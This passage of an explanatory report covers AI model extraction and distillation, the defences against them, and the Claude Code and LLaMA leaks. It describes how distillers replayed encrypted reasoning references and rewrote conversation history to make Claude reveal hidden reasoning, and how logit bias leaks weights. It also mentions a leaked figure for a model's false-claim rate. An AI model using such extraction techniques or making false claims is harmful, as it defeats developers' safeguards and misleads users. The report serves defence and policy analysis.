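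Later researchers have had to work with less information. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, report that most commercial services now reveal the probability of only the token the model chose and no longer offer logit bias. Their method uses those probabilities, and the time a model takes to start answering, to estimate its width, depth and total size. On 32 open models, the width estimates were off by 23% on average. For models with at least three billion weights, the estimates of depth and total size were off by about 53%. The method recovers no weights, and for models with billions of weights it needs more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost over $200,000 at $1 per million tokens.

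The most recent result, *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (October 2026), recovers actual weights from a tiny model without access to probabilities. If a service offers logit bias, an attacker can raise a token's score until the model chooses it, and the increase required reveals the gap between that token's original score and the highest one. The attack also recovers the original scores themselves, including the constant that earlier attacks could not determine. The researchers used this method to extract the model's whole last layer, but again could not tell which of many equivalent versions the model used. That layer contains 512 × 64 = 32,768 numbers, while the one in the largest LLaMA is 8,000 times as big.

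A developer can therefore hinder the known attacks on weights by removing logit bias or replacing it with a list of banned tokens, though some customers then lose a useful way to control the format or wording of answers. There is no such simple remedy for distillation, because it needs only ordinary text.

### How distillation copies an ability

A rival with no delivery records could imitate the courier's hosted model without having its file or formula. The rival would ask the model about 10,000 imaginary trips, then train its own model as the courier did, using the courier's estimates in place of the times drivers recorded. If the rival chose the same formula, its weights would settle close to 3.1, 1.9 and 5.2. A neural network with 500 weights would give nearly the same estimates using completely different numbers.

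Engineers call the language model that supplies the answers the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. The training program gives the student a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, then checks what probability the student assigns to the teacher's next token. If the probability is 20%, the program adjusts the student's weights slightly to raise it, perhaps to 21%, and goes on to the next token. After enough examples, the student writes more like the teacher, even when given prompts that were not in the training examples.

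An answer that shows its working gives away more than one that states only the result. A student model that learns only that a trip takes 21 minutes learns little about other trips. A worked answer ("4 kilometres at 3 minutes each is 12, 2 stops at 2 minutes each is 4, plus 5 for parking") contains a method. Leading models write out intermediate steps like these before they answer. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, this reasoning is a prime target for distillers, and companies usually hide the full version from users.

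A teacher can also score several attempts by the student at the same task, and training then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This copies the teacher's judgment, and the distiller may never train on an answer the teacher wrote.

A small collection of a model's answers can be useful for training another model. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 experiment at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the approach is attractive because a developer pays for a difficult answer once and can then reuse it in training.

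Distillation resembles cloning a program from its behaviour, as the ArtCraft team did with Photoshop. In both cases, the imitator makes something new without obtaining the secret file. But someone cloning a program has to work out what each feature does and write code that does the same, although AI can now do much of this. A distiller can copy the original model's skill at debugging without being able to explain that skill. The copy is also approximate, and will be best on the kinds of question the distiller asked but may fail on others.

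The developer of a hosted model can watch for distillation and try to stop it, because the distiller has to request answers from the model's host. The exception is a distiller that can buy answers someone else has collected. Adobe lacks this advantage, since someone who wants to clone Photoshop can study a single copy in private without Adobe ever knowing.

### The campaigns that developers have reported

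In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China, and it said the developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach, though the number varied widely between accounts. A single reseller of access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

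Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gave much larger figures. The table shows the minimum number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to each developer in the two reports.

| Developer | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
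| Zhipu (also called Z.AI) | Not named | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 in 20 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |

The September figures add up to about 190 million. They cover different periods, so the totals don't reliably show who collected fastest. DeepSeek's total is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily average of about 860,000 is roughly half of Alibaba's 1.6 million. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account.

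Anthropic also said that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly sent some of their users' requests to Claude, passed off Claude's answers as their own models' work, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic believes that one of these users, who was analysing surveillance footage, was probably linked to the Chinese military. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, allegedly bought transcripts from companies that had recorded their customers' conversations with Claude.

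OpenAI also told a US House committee in February that Chinese firms had taken extensive data from ChatGPT to improve their models, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Accuses 3 Chinese Companies Of Mass AI Data Harvesting*. VOA reports that OpenAI more recently said it had disrupted an effort to extract hidden reasoning from its models, and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

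Moonshot has denied that its Kimi K3 model owes its performance to distillation. In July, before Anthropic's September report, it told a Chinese newspaper that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. That could be true even if Moonshot also collected Claude's answers. Z.AI did not respond when Reuters asked about the effect of the safeguards on its next model.

Anthropic's evidence for who was behind the accounts includes internet addresses, shared payment methods, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. The company could trace some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. Outsiders can't check most of this, but the methods are common in fraud investigations.

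The counts are much weaker evidence of how much ability anyone copied. An exchange may be one line or a long programming session, and a distiller may discard most of the exchanges it collects. Most of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Zhipu were used to clean up material Zhipu had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, which is valuable but isn't distillation. Anthropic says its own experiments produced large gains with fewer exchanges than these campaigns took, so the last hundred million may have added little. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the teacher's answers, and only the accused companies could do that with their own models.

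Even people with better information disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, including better engineering, algorithms and data.

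### Making answers harder to harvest

The most direct defence is to hide the model's reasoning. Claude gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. The model may need the full text when a conversation continues, so the service gives the customer's program an encrypted reference to send back with the next request. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, sent them in new conversations and got Claude to write out the reasoning.

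A program that uses a model through an API normally sends back the whole conversation with every request, so its operator can rewrite earlier parts. Distillers used this to create a history in which Claude would reveal its reasoning. Anthropic responded by restricting such changes. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, a French report on the measures Anthropic described in October 2026, explains the new limits. API accounts created since August 31 cannot alter certain earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older models, which have weaker protections, cannot read the reasoning of newer ones. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made the original request can reuse the reasoning.

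Account checks make it harder to collect answers in bulk. If an account seems to be reselling access or operating from a country Anthropic doesn't serve, the company can demand proof of identity and ban the account if the holder doesn't provide it. Anthropic also tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts, because banning them one at a time achieves little. When it banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

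Developers also look for patterns across accounts. A request for a careful data analysis with complete reasoning is ordinary on its own, but not when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations on it, all aimed at the same narrow skill. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs trained to recognise particular kinds of request, to block attempts to extract reasoning. In February it said that MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, which is hard to explain as ordinary use.

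Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that these measures cut the data distillers harvested by about 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic counted tokens of extracted reasoning. The company can count only what it detects on its own service, so the figure excludes data it missed or that distillers took from other developers. Even after a large cut, distillers may have enough data to be useful. A 99% cut to the September total of 190 million exchanges would have left 1.9 million, and the Shanghai researchers used 10,750 examples.

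Distillers can also move to a different teacher. Zhipu gave up on distilling cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's Fable model and switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards. A developer that improves its defences protects its own answers, but rivals can still learn similar skills from other models unless other developers improve theirs too. A distiller could also run an open-weight model on its own machines, where nobody else would monitor its queries.

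### What honest users pay

When a developer hides a model's reasoning, customers can no longer follow the full steps to find where an answer went wrong. Programs that edit earlier messages, such as to shorten a long conversation, may also need changes. KultureGeek reports that some customers have already had to adapt their software.

Classifiers also flag some legitimate requests by mistake. Anthropic says its own wrongly flag less than 0.1% of them. At a rate of 0.1%, a service that received 100 million legitimate requests a day would wrongly flag 100,000 of them. Since September 24, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, to make repeated attempts expensive. As Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out, a legitimate customer can therefore pay for a request and get nothing.

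Identity checks and pattern detection reduce users' privacy somewhat. PC Gamer's *Anthropic is loudly complaining about other companies using Claude* mentions a reader's observation that a company able to trace accounts to particular laboratories can apparently identify its users easily. The developer also loses revenue. Anthropic says it has turned away a significant amount, equivalent to trillions of tokens, from networks linked to distillation. A smaller developer that needed the income might be slower to ban customers who spend so much.

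### Whether the safeguards slowed Chinese developers

Reuters published two reports in November 2026 that don't depend on the American companies' figures. For the investigation describing the Shanghai experiment, it reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that distillation had spread from universities into industry. Alibaba researchers, for example, described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. Government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to distil American models.

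These documents are good evidence that the practice is common, since the people involved described it themselves. They are weaker evidence for Anthropic's account of covert campaigns, because researchers who publish their method are not hiding it, and several of the projects trained small models for narrow tasks. The documents also do not show how much American models contributed to the leading Chinese ones.

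The other report, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, concerns leading models. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November, but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. Another source said safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, which had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

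The same report also covers American controls on computer chips, a separate cause of delay. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires licences for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. The source on Z.AI said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot forecast that the rule could double the time between its major releases, from six months to a year or more, but only if the company loses all its overseas computing power.

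Safeguards against distillation and limits on computing power mostly affect different stages of training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the safeguards affect post-training, which improves a model's performance on particular tasks, and therefore near-term updates. Limits on computing power affect pretraining, the long first stage that gives a new flagship model its basic abilities. A rule that began on November 19 can hardly explain most of the delay to a model that was due that month. So the safeguards probably had some effect, although the evidence is one anonymous source who called them a partial cause. Z.AI also released a different model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime, so the safeguards did not stop its work.

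### The law and the White House memorandum

Distillation is not illegal in itself, and developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use restrict customers from training competing models on the answers, but the developer has no copyright in those answers, and American courts have not settled whether collecting them can count as improper means under trade secret law. A developer has a stronger complaint about stolen credit cards, stolen API keys and false identities, because using them can be unlawful whatever the person does with the answers. That complaint does not apply to a company that only buys transcripts from a reseller.

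The American government has tried to distinguish ordinary distillation from large covert campaigns. On April 23, 2026, the White House's science and technology office sent federal departments and agencies a memorandum on the subject, known as NSTM-4. The Tribune's *US flags industrial-scale AI model distillation by Chinese firms* quotes its central claim, that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. According to the memorandum, they used tens of thousands of accounts to avoid detection and prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

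In the memorandum, the government promises to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The memorandum does not make distillation an offence. According to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026), it accepts that distilled models do not fully match the originals, but says they can perform comparably on selected tests at lower cost. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, who signed the memorandum, also argued that as detection improves, companies that rely on distillation should have little confidence in the models they build. Z.AI's delay gives his argument some support, but Moonshot's switch to other teacher models counts against it.

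Congress has considered stronger measures. A House committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act the day before the memorandum. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require assessments of such campaigns, create a public list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that the administration accused Moonshot in July of distilling Anthropic's Fable. The same article quotes Kratsios as saying that legitimate distillation plays "a vital role" in open innovation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions that month for campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft".

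Nobody has defined exactly where that line is. When American officials raised the matter in July, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins, according to one of Reuters' sources.

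Supporters of government action argue that more than profit is at stake. Anthropic says that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model, and that general reasoning learned from Claude can help such a model with dangerous tasks even if few of the exchanges it was trained on were about them. CNAS (2026), a Washington research organisation, says that each generation of distilled models brings Chinese developers gains just as AI is starting to speed up AI research. An essay from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American campaign as a sign of unease about China's progress, especially its open models. Both could be true, since a government may have sound safety reasons for a policy that also protects its companies from competition.

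### The charge of double standards

When Anthropic accused other companies in February of training their models on Claude's output, PC Gamer pointed out that AI developers had trained their own models on other people's writing, usually without asking. An American court had ruled that Anthropic's training on copyrighted books was fair use, and the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had obtained pirated copies of authors' works.

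A developer can answer that a distilled model competes directly with its teacher, whereas a chatbot does not replace a particular novel. This answer is weaker for journalists, illustrators and programmers, whose customers may well use a model instead. The developer can also say that distillers broke terms they had accepted, but website owners have terms too, and many object to having their pages collected for training.

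A developer could object to how a distiller got the model's answers, without claiming to own everything the model writes. The dispute over the books suggests that this narrower complaint is easier to defend. The court accepted the training, but Anthropic still paid a large sum because of how it had acquired some of the copies.

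## Responding when code or weights leak

A developer cannot make a leaked file secret again, but it can limit how many people get a copy and who profits from it. The source code of a popular Anthropic product leaked in 2026, and the weights of a Meta language model leaked in 2023. Both files spread within hours, and both companies responded with copyright notices, which suit code much better than weights.

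### Claude Code, March 2026

Claude Code is a programming assistant that customers install on their own computers. It sends requests to a Claude model, which Anthropic hosts, and carries out the model's instructions, such as editing a file or running a test. Many customers installed it from npm, a public site for JavaScript programs.

Anthropic published version 2.1.88 at 6:36 p.m. US Eastern time on March 30, according to the site's timestamps, quoted in *Claude Code Leak Claims in April 2026* (2026). The package included a 59.8-megabyte debugging file that should have stayed inside the company. VentureBeat (2026) reports that by 4:23 the next morning, nearly ten hours later, Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain firm Solayer Labs, had posted a download link on X.

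The debugging file was a source map. Firms that distribute JavaScript usually minify it first, which shortens the names and removes the comments. In JavaScript, the courier's three functions might shrink to this:

`function a(b,c){return 3*b+2*c+5}`

A source map connects the shortened code to the original lines so engineers can trace a fault. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that the source map in this leak also pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage. The archive held the complete source code, about 512,000 lines in some 1,900 files.

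Some programmers thought the damage was overstated. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) quotes one who pointed out that Anthropic had always shipped the minified code, with the relevant prompts in readable text. But the archive saved rivals the work of reconstructing the program and included comments that nobody could have reconstructed. According to VentureBeat, notes in the code gave a false-claim rate of 29 to 30% for one model version, up from 16.7% in an earlier version. Rivals could also see dozens of features Anthropic had built but not released.

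Within hours, programmers had put copies on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Many made forks, or personal copies, of other people's repositories (project folders). Counts of the forks range from more than 40,000 in *Inside Claude Code* to 82,000 in The Hacker News (2026). Within 24 hours, criminals had set up fake repositories that offered the leaked code but installed password-stealing software, according to the security company Trend Micro.

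Anthropic withdrew the package and released the next version about 25 hours after the faulty one. It also sent GitHub takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Under this American law, a website is protected from damages over its users' copying if it promptly removes what a copyright owner reports. GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories.

Many of those repositories contained nothing secret. Thousands of people had legitimately forked Anthropic's own public repository for Claude Code. GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process* (2014) explains that the site takes down forks only if the notice explicitly includes them. When a notice alleges that most forks in a network of more than 100 repositories infringe, GitHub may disable the whole network, so one careless sentence can affect thousands of people. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins,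 2026) reports that Anthropic cut its request back to one repository and 96 forks within hours, and that GitHub restored the others. The 8,100 in the title is the number of repositories, not notices.

### Why the rewrite was not a clean-room rewrite

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's programming tool Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in Python, and published the result as Claw-Code. It collected 100,000 stars (GitHub bookmarks) in a day. Reports disagree about the timing. The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedown Requests To Remove 8,000+ Copies of Claude Code* (2026), says the rewrite followed the takedown requests and was meant to keep the information available without risking another takedown. Mondaq says the Python version appeared before GitHub could process the requests.

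Jin called Claw-Code a clean-room rewrite. Gregg and Koustenis (2026) explain in *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* that in such a rewrite, one team normally studies a program and describes what it does. A separate team, which has never seen the original code, then writes a new program from the description. Phoenix Technologies used this method in 1984 to clone the start-up software of IBM's personal computer, and Accolade's manual for Sega's console served a similar purpose. A copyright owner has to prove copying, and the second team's records show that it never had access to the original code.

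Jin gave the leaked source code directly to the AI tool that wrote the new version, so it makes no difference whether Jin personally read the code. If someone with the courier's source code asks an AI tool to translate it into Python, the translation will probably keep separate functions for driving and unloading, and add the five minutes in the same place. A programmer who knew only the formula might have written a single line. Anyone may use the arithmetic, but the way the courier's programmer organised it may be protected expression.

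Some commenters on Slashdot argued that a Rust version of the leaked code had been made by two AI agents, one describing the code and the other writing from the description. This would be much closer to a traditional clean room, provided the description covered only what the program does and the second agent had not been trained on the original. Gregg and Koustenis knew of no court that had ruled on any AI-assisted clean room.

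Even a genuine clean-room rewrite protects mainly against copyright claims, because a description based on a leaked file can reveal its secrets without copying any of its code. In *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), a federal appeals court found that a rewritten program did not infringe copyright, but sent the trade secret claims back for further proceedings.

To prove that Claw-Code infringes, Anthropic would still have to show that it is substantially similar to the protected parts of the original, even though it was not written in a clean room. The change of programming language doesn't settle that question either way. Anthropic had not sued over the rewrite by April 8, and Jenkins reported on April 30 that the rewrite was still online.

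A lawsuit would also raise the question of who wrote Claude Code. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Anthropic's product chief, Mike Krieger, had said the company's products were "being entirely written by Claude". heise online's *Claude Code Leak* cites reports that put the share at about 90%. American copyright requires a human author, so a defendant would quote such statements in court.

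Anthropic could reply that its engineers designed the program's structure, edited the results and wrote some of the code. This argument is strongest against exact copies, which include whatever people contributed. It is weaker against a rewrite, because Anthropic would have to identify human expression that remains in the translated code. Jin might have the same problem if somebody copied Claw-Code, since an AI tool wrote much of that too.

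### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta introduced LLaMA on February 24, 2023, in four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It offered them to approved researchers under a noncommercial licence and sent each a download link. A week later, someone posted the weights as a torrent on the anonymous message board 4chan. A torrent is hard to stop because downloaders pass pieces of the files to one another, so there is no central copy to delete.

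An independent researcher known as shawwn started downloading the torrent, but it was going to take more than 16 hours. The files that had already arrived included the leaker's own download link, which still worked and fetched the models from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. The four models have 118 billion weights in total, or about 236 gigabytes at two bytes each, so downloading them all at that speed would take about 18 minutes.

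The researcher told everyone about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. About 90 minutes later, people could download the files again, because shawwn had put a full copy on a Cloudflare storage service that does not charge for downloads and had changed a download script to use it.

For the first few days, many people who tried LLaMA thought it was poor. According to shawwn, Meta's inference code had bad default settings, including no penalty for repeating words. Changing a few settings immediately improved the answers. Meta's researchers presumably knew more about running the model than the people who downloaded it, but that advantage lasted less than a week.

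In a statement to Vice (*Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*), Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. On March 20, a firm acting for Meta sent GitHub a notice about shawwn's repository, llama-dl. In it, Meta (2023) described itself as "the copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights" in LLaMA but did not explain what was original about the weights or who their author was. GitHub disabled a network of 403 repositories, but this did not affect the torrent.

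Another takedown request, which Vice quotes, alleged "a copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use". The word "or" would have let Meta complain even if it held no copyright, but GitHub's process does not cover unauthorised use alone. GitHub instructs owners that DMCA notices apply only to copyrighted content, and that facts, including data, generally do not qualify for copyright.

Meta does not appear to have sued anyone over the leak or to have explained why not. A lawsuit could not have recovered the copies, and it might have produced a ruling that copyright does not protect weights, which would have weakened the licences for Meta's later models. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and allowed most commercial uses, so it then had little to gain from pursuing people who had the older model.

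The notices and the licence still influenced people who wanted to stay on good terms with Meta. Stanford researchers who had fine-tuned LLaMA into a model called Alpaca held back its weights while they consulted the company, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. Meta may still send some notices. According to Techyon, a project called Heretic removed Llama-based models in 2026 after receiving one.

Mistral reacted more calmly when an employee of an early customer posted a watermarked copy of one of its old models in January 2024. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the leak and suggested that the uploader credit Mistral, but did not demand the file's removal.

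### What to do, and which laws help

The table lists the main steps in the United States, in the order a developer would normally start them. Several will overlap.

| Step | Legal tool for source code | Legal tool for weights |
|---|---|---|
| Contain the leak | None for its own systems, contracts for partners' systems | The same |
| Preserve evidence | A DMCA subpoena can make a host identify an uploader | The developer usually has to sue an unnamed person first, then ask for a subpoena |
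| Notify hosts | DMCA notice | No dependable equivalent, only the host's own rules or a court order |
| Sue identifiable users | Copyright, contract, trade secret | Contract and trade secret |
| Replace what leaked | None needed | None needed |

To contain a leak, the developer withdraws the file, closes any links to it and cancels any passwords or keys it contains. The developer also has to fix the cause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025. If Anthropic brought a trade secret claim over the 2026 leak, the defendant could cite the earlier one as evidence that Anthropic's precautions were not reasonable. Gregg and Koustenis say such a claim would depend on the owner's overall security and how promptly the owner acted.

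The developer should save its access logs before engineers rebuild the affected machines, and record where each public copy appeared and what was in it. Meta probably had enough evidence to identify the leaker because, as shawwn pointed out, it could compare the link inside the torrent with its list of links sent to researchers.

Takedown notices work quickly but may not keep a file offline. If the uploader sends a counter notice, GitHub restores the material within 10 to 14 days unless the owner shows that it has sued. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Restores Repo of GTA Mod ‘Multi Theft Auto’* describes how GitHub restored a fan project after Take-Two accused it of sharing leaked source code but did not sue. A developer that sends a notice over weights therefore has about two weeks after a counter notice to decide whether to defend its copyright in court. It can also owe damages if it knowingly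 makes a false claim.

A developer without a copyright claim has its best case against the person who leaked the weights, who has usually broken a contract or a duty of confidentiality. American trade secret law can also apply to anyone who knowingly uses a secret that got out by accident, and in extraordinary cases a judge can order copies seized to stop them spreading. Neither remedy is much use once the weights are generally known, and people who download them from a public site usually haven't agreed to a contract. Henderson and Lemley expect little help from the DMCA or the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

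Replacing leaked code can require redesigning parts of it as well as publishing a clean package. A commenter quoted by InfoQ warned that knowing where Claude Code checks for malicious instructions makes those checks easier to get around. Anthropic can redesign the checks and send customers an update. A developer whose weights leak can only offer a better model or a lower price, because it can't change the copies other people are running.

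### Proving that a rival's model is a copy

If a rival releases a suspiciously good model after a leak, the developer has to show where that model came from. Experts can compare the two models' weights, as they did for Douyin. A close match is strong evidence of copying only for large models, whose weights depend heavily on chance. It would prove nothing about the courier's model, because any rival that used the same formula and trained on similar trips would get nearly the same three numbers.

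One measure of the match is correlation, which is 1 when two lists of numbers rise and fall together exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. Across a million pairs of unrelated random numbers, it will nearly always be within 0.003 of zero. If a thief's fine-tuning shifted each weight of a stolen model at random by about a tenth of its typical size, the correlation with the original would still be about 0.995. Real weights are not purely random, so the experts should also compare the original with models they know are independent.

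A thief can disguise a copy by reordering units within a layer. Many units can swap places without changing the model's answers, as long as the connected weights move with them. The experts would then have to work out which units correspond before comparing the weights. They also need the rival's weights, which they can get if the rival has published them or a court orders it to hand them over.

A fingerprint is a set of features that a model already has, such as its answers to some unusual questions. The developer can choose these features after a leak and can often test a rival's hosted model by sending it the same questions. But a match may not prove that the rival has the weights, because a model distilled from the original model's answers could give similar ones. A watermark is a pattern that the developer adds before releasing or sharing the model. A developer who gives each recipient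 a different watermark can also find out whose copy leaked.

Chistyakova and Pautov (2025), in *ActiveMark*, tested a watermark for image models. The owner picks some private pictures and a 32-bit message. For each picture, a small extra network inserts the message partway through the model, and another network reads it from the final output. The owner trains these networks together with the model's later layers until the message comes through reliably. To test a suspect model, the owner inserts the message in the same way and reads it back. A picture counts as a match if no more than five bits are wrong.

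The researchers calculated that an unrelated model has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching on more than 600 pictures, and that a copy has at most a 1 in 1 million chance of matching on fewer than 750. Both bounds depend on each picture being an independent test. In practice, a change that erases the message from one picture may well erase it from most, so the risk of missing a copy could be much higher.

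The watermark survived fine-tuning well when the researchers inserted it in the right part of the model. They fine-tuned a watermarked version of CLIP, a widely used image model, to outline objects in pictures. With the message inserted at the model's 12th block of layers, 98.3% of the test pictures still matched, even with a stricter limit of four wrong bits. At the 14th block, only 61% did. These results don't show that a watermark in a language model would last as well. The owner also needs access to the suspect model's internals, so they couldn't run this test on a rival's hosted model without the rival's cooperation or a court order.

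### Which loss is worse, and for whom

A developer that sells hosted access would usually lose more from leaked weights than from leaked code. Someone with a copy of Claude Code still needs a model to use with it, and may pay Anthropic for one. VentureBeat estimated that Claude Code was bringing in $2.5 billion a year and called the leak a boost for competitors, while Axios judged that the leak would not sink Anthropic. If Claude's weights had leaked instead, other firms could have sold the same model without paying to train it.

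The LLaMA leak hurt Meta less because Meta was not selling access to the model and soon decided to give away its successors. A source code leak can be more serious for a firm whose whole product is an ordinary program, but the firm can at least use copyright to remove exact copies. If the weights of a hosted model leaked, its developer might lose its main product and not have that remedy.

A code leak may put customers at more risk than a weight leak. Claude Code can edit files and run commands on their computers, so an attacker who has studied its source could harm them directly, at least until they install an update. Leaked weights do not give an attacker a way into customers' machines.

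The worst case for the public is a leak of weights that can help someone carry out a serious attack, because the developer cannot restore safeguards on the leaked copies or shut them down.

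## Estimating how long the secret keeps its value

A weight file can lose its value without leaking. Suppose the courier's rival records its own deliveries for a few months and trains a model on them, ending up with weights of 3.0, 2.0 and 5.3. The courier's 75 bytes are still secret, but the rival no longer needs them.

Secrecy gives a developer lead time, the period in which it can sell an ability that rivals cannot match. The lead ends when a rival matches the ability by any route, including lawful independent training, hiring, published research or distillation. To decide how much to spend on guarding a model, a developer first has to estimate how long it would stay ahead if nobody stole anything.

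### What firms say protects their inventions

For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh asked managers of American manufacturers' research laboratories how they protected the profits from their inventions. They sent questionnaires to 3,240 laboratories in 1994, received 1,478 replies, and left very small firms out of the analysis. The table shows the average share of inventions for which managers considered each method effective.

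| Method | New products | New production processes |
|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| The firm's own manufacturing | 46% | 43% |
| The firm's own sales and service | 43% | 31% |
| Patents | 35% | 23% |
| Other legal means | 21% | 15% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because firms combine methods. Lead time and secrecy are too close to rank for products, but secrecy is clearly ahead for processes. This is probably because outsiders can examine a product but seldom see how a factory makes it. Training a hosted model is more like a production process, since customers see the model's answers but not how the developer trained it.

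The survey is more than thirty years old and covers manufacturing, not software. It also counts all inventions equally, though a firm that protects only one invention in ten with a patent may earn most of its profit from that one.

The 2008 Berkeley Patent Survey is closer to the AI industry. *High Technology Entrepreneurs and the Patent System* summarises replies from 1,332 American start-ups in biotechnology, medical devices, computer hardware, software and internet services. Overall, the start-ups considered being first to market their most important advantage, according to a York University note on the survey, although biotechnology firms put patents slightly ahead. Software firms ranked patents last of seven options. Techdirt's *Software Firms Overwhelmingly Against Patents* (2010) reports that they put being first at the top, followed by "complementary assets", such as scarce services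 that go with the software.

About two-thirds of the software firms had no patents and were not seeking any. Fewer than one in ten of the companies contacted replied, and firms with patents had more reason to answer a patent survey, so the true share may be higher. Both surveys record what managers believed, which may differ from what they would do if the law changed.

### When copyright in software narrowed

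A 1995 court ruling offers some evidence of what firms do. Borland had copied the menu commands of Lotus 1-2-3, a popular spreadsheet, so that customers could switch to its own product without learning new commands. In *Lotus v. Borland*, a federal appeals court held that copyright did not cover the commands because they were a method of operation. The Supreme Court split evenly the next year, which left the ruling in place.

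Lerner and Zhu (2007), in *What is the Impact of Software Patent Shifts?*, found that software firms that lost copyright protection increased their patenting more than others did in the following years. They found little evidence that this harmed the firms, and those that relied more on patents did better in some respects.

This is probably the closest thing to a natural experiment on the loss of copyright, but other things were changing at the same time. Hall and MacGarvie (2009) point out that the most important expansion of software patents came in 1994 and 1995, just as the internet was taking off. Some of the extra patenting, and some of the firms' success, may have had nothing to do with *Lotus*.

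The ruling also took much less protection from software firms than an AI developer may lack, since the firms still had copyright in their code and could still hide the source. A developer with no copyright in its weights could patent a new training method, but it would have to publish the method and would struggle to find out whether a rival was using it in private. Cohen and colleagues give the difficulty of detecting such use as a reason firms find patents less effective for processes than for products.

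### How far open-weight models trail

Once a model with open weights matches a closed one, any company with enough computing power can sell the same ability. The closed developer's lead therefore lasts at most about as long as the delay between the two releases, and it may end sooner if another closed model catches up.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match closed ones, as of December 3, 2026, using an index that combines many tests into one score. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337 when its weights came out on November 4. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

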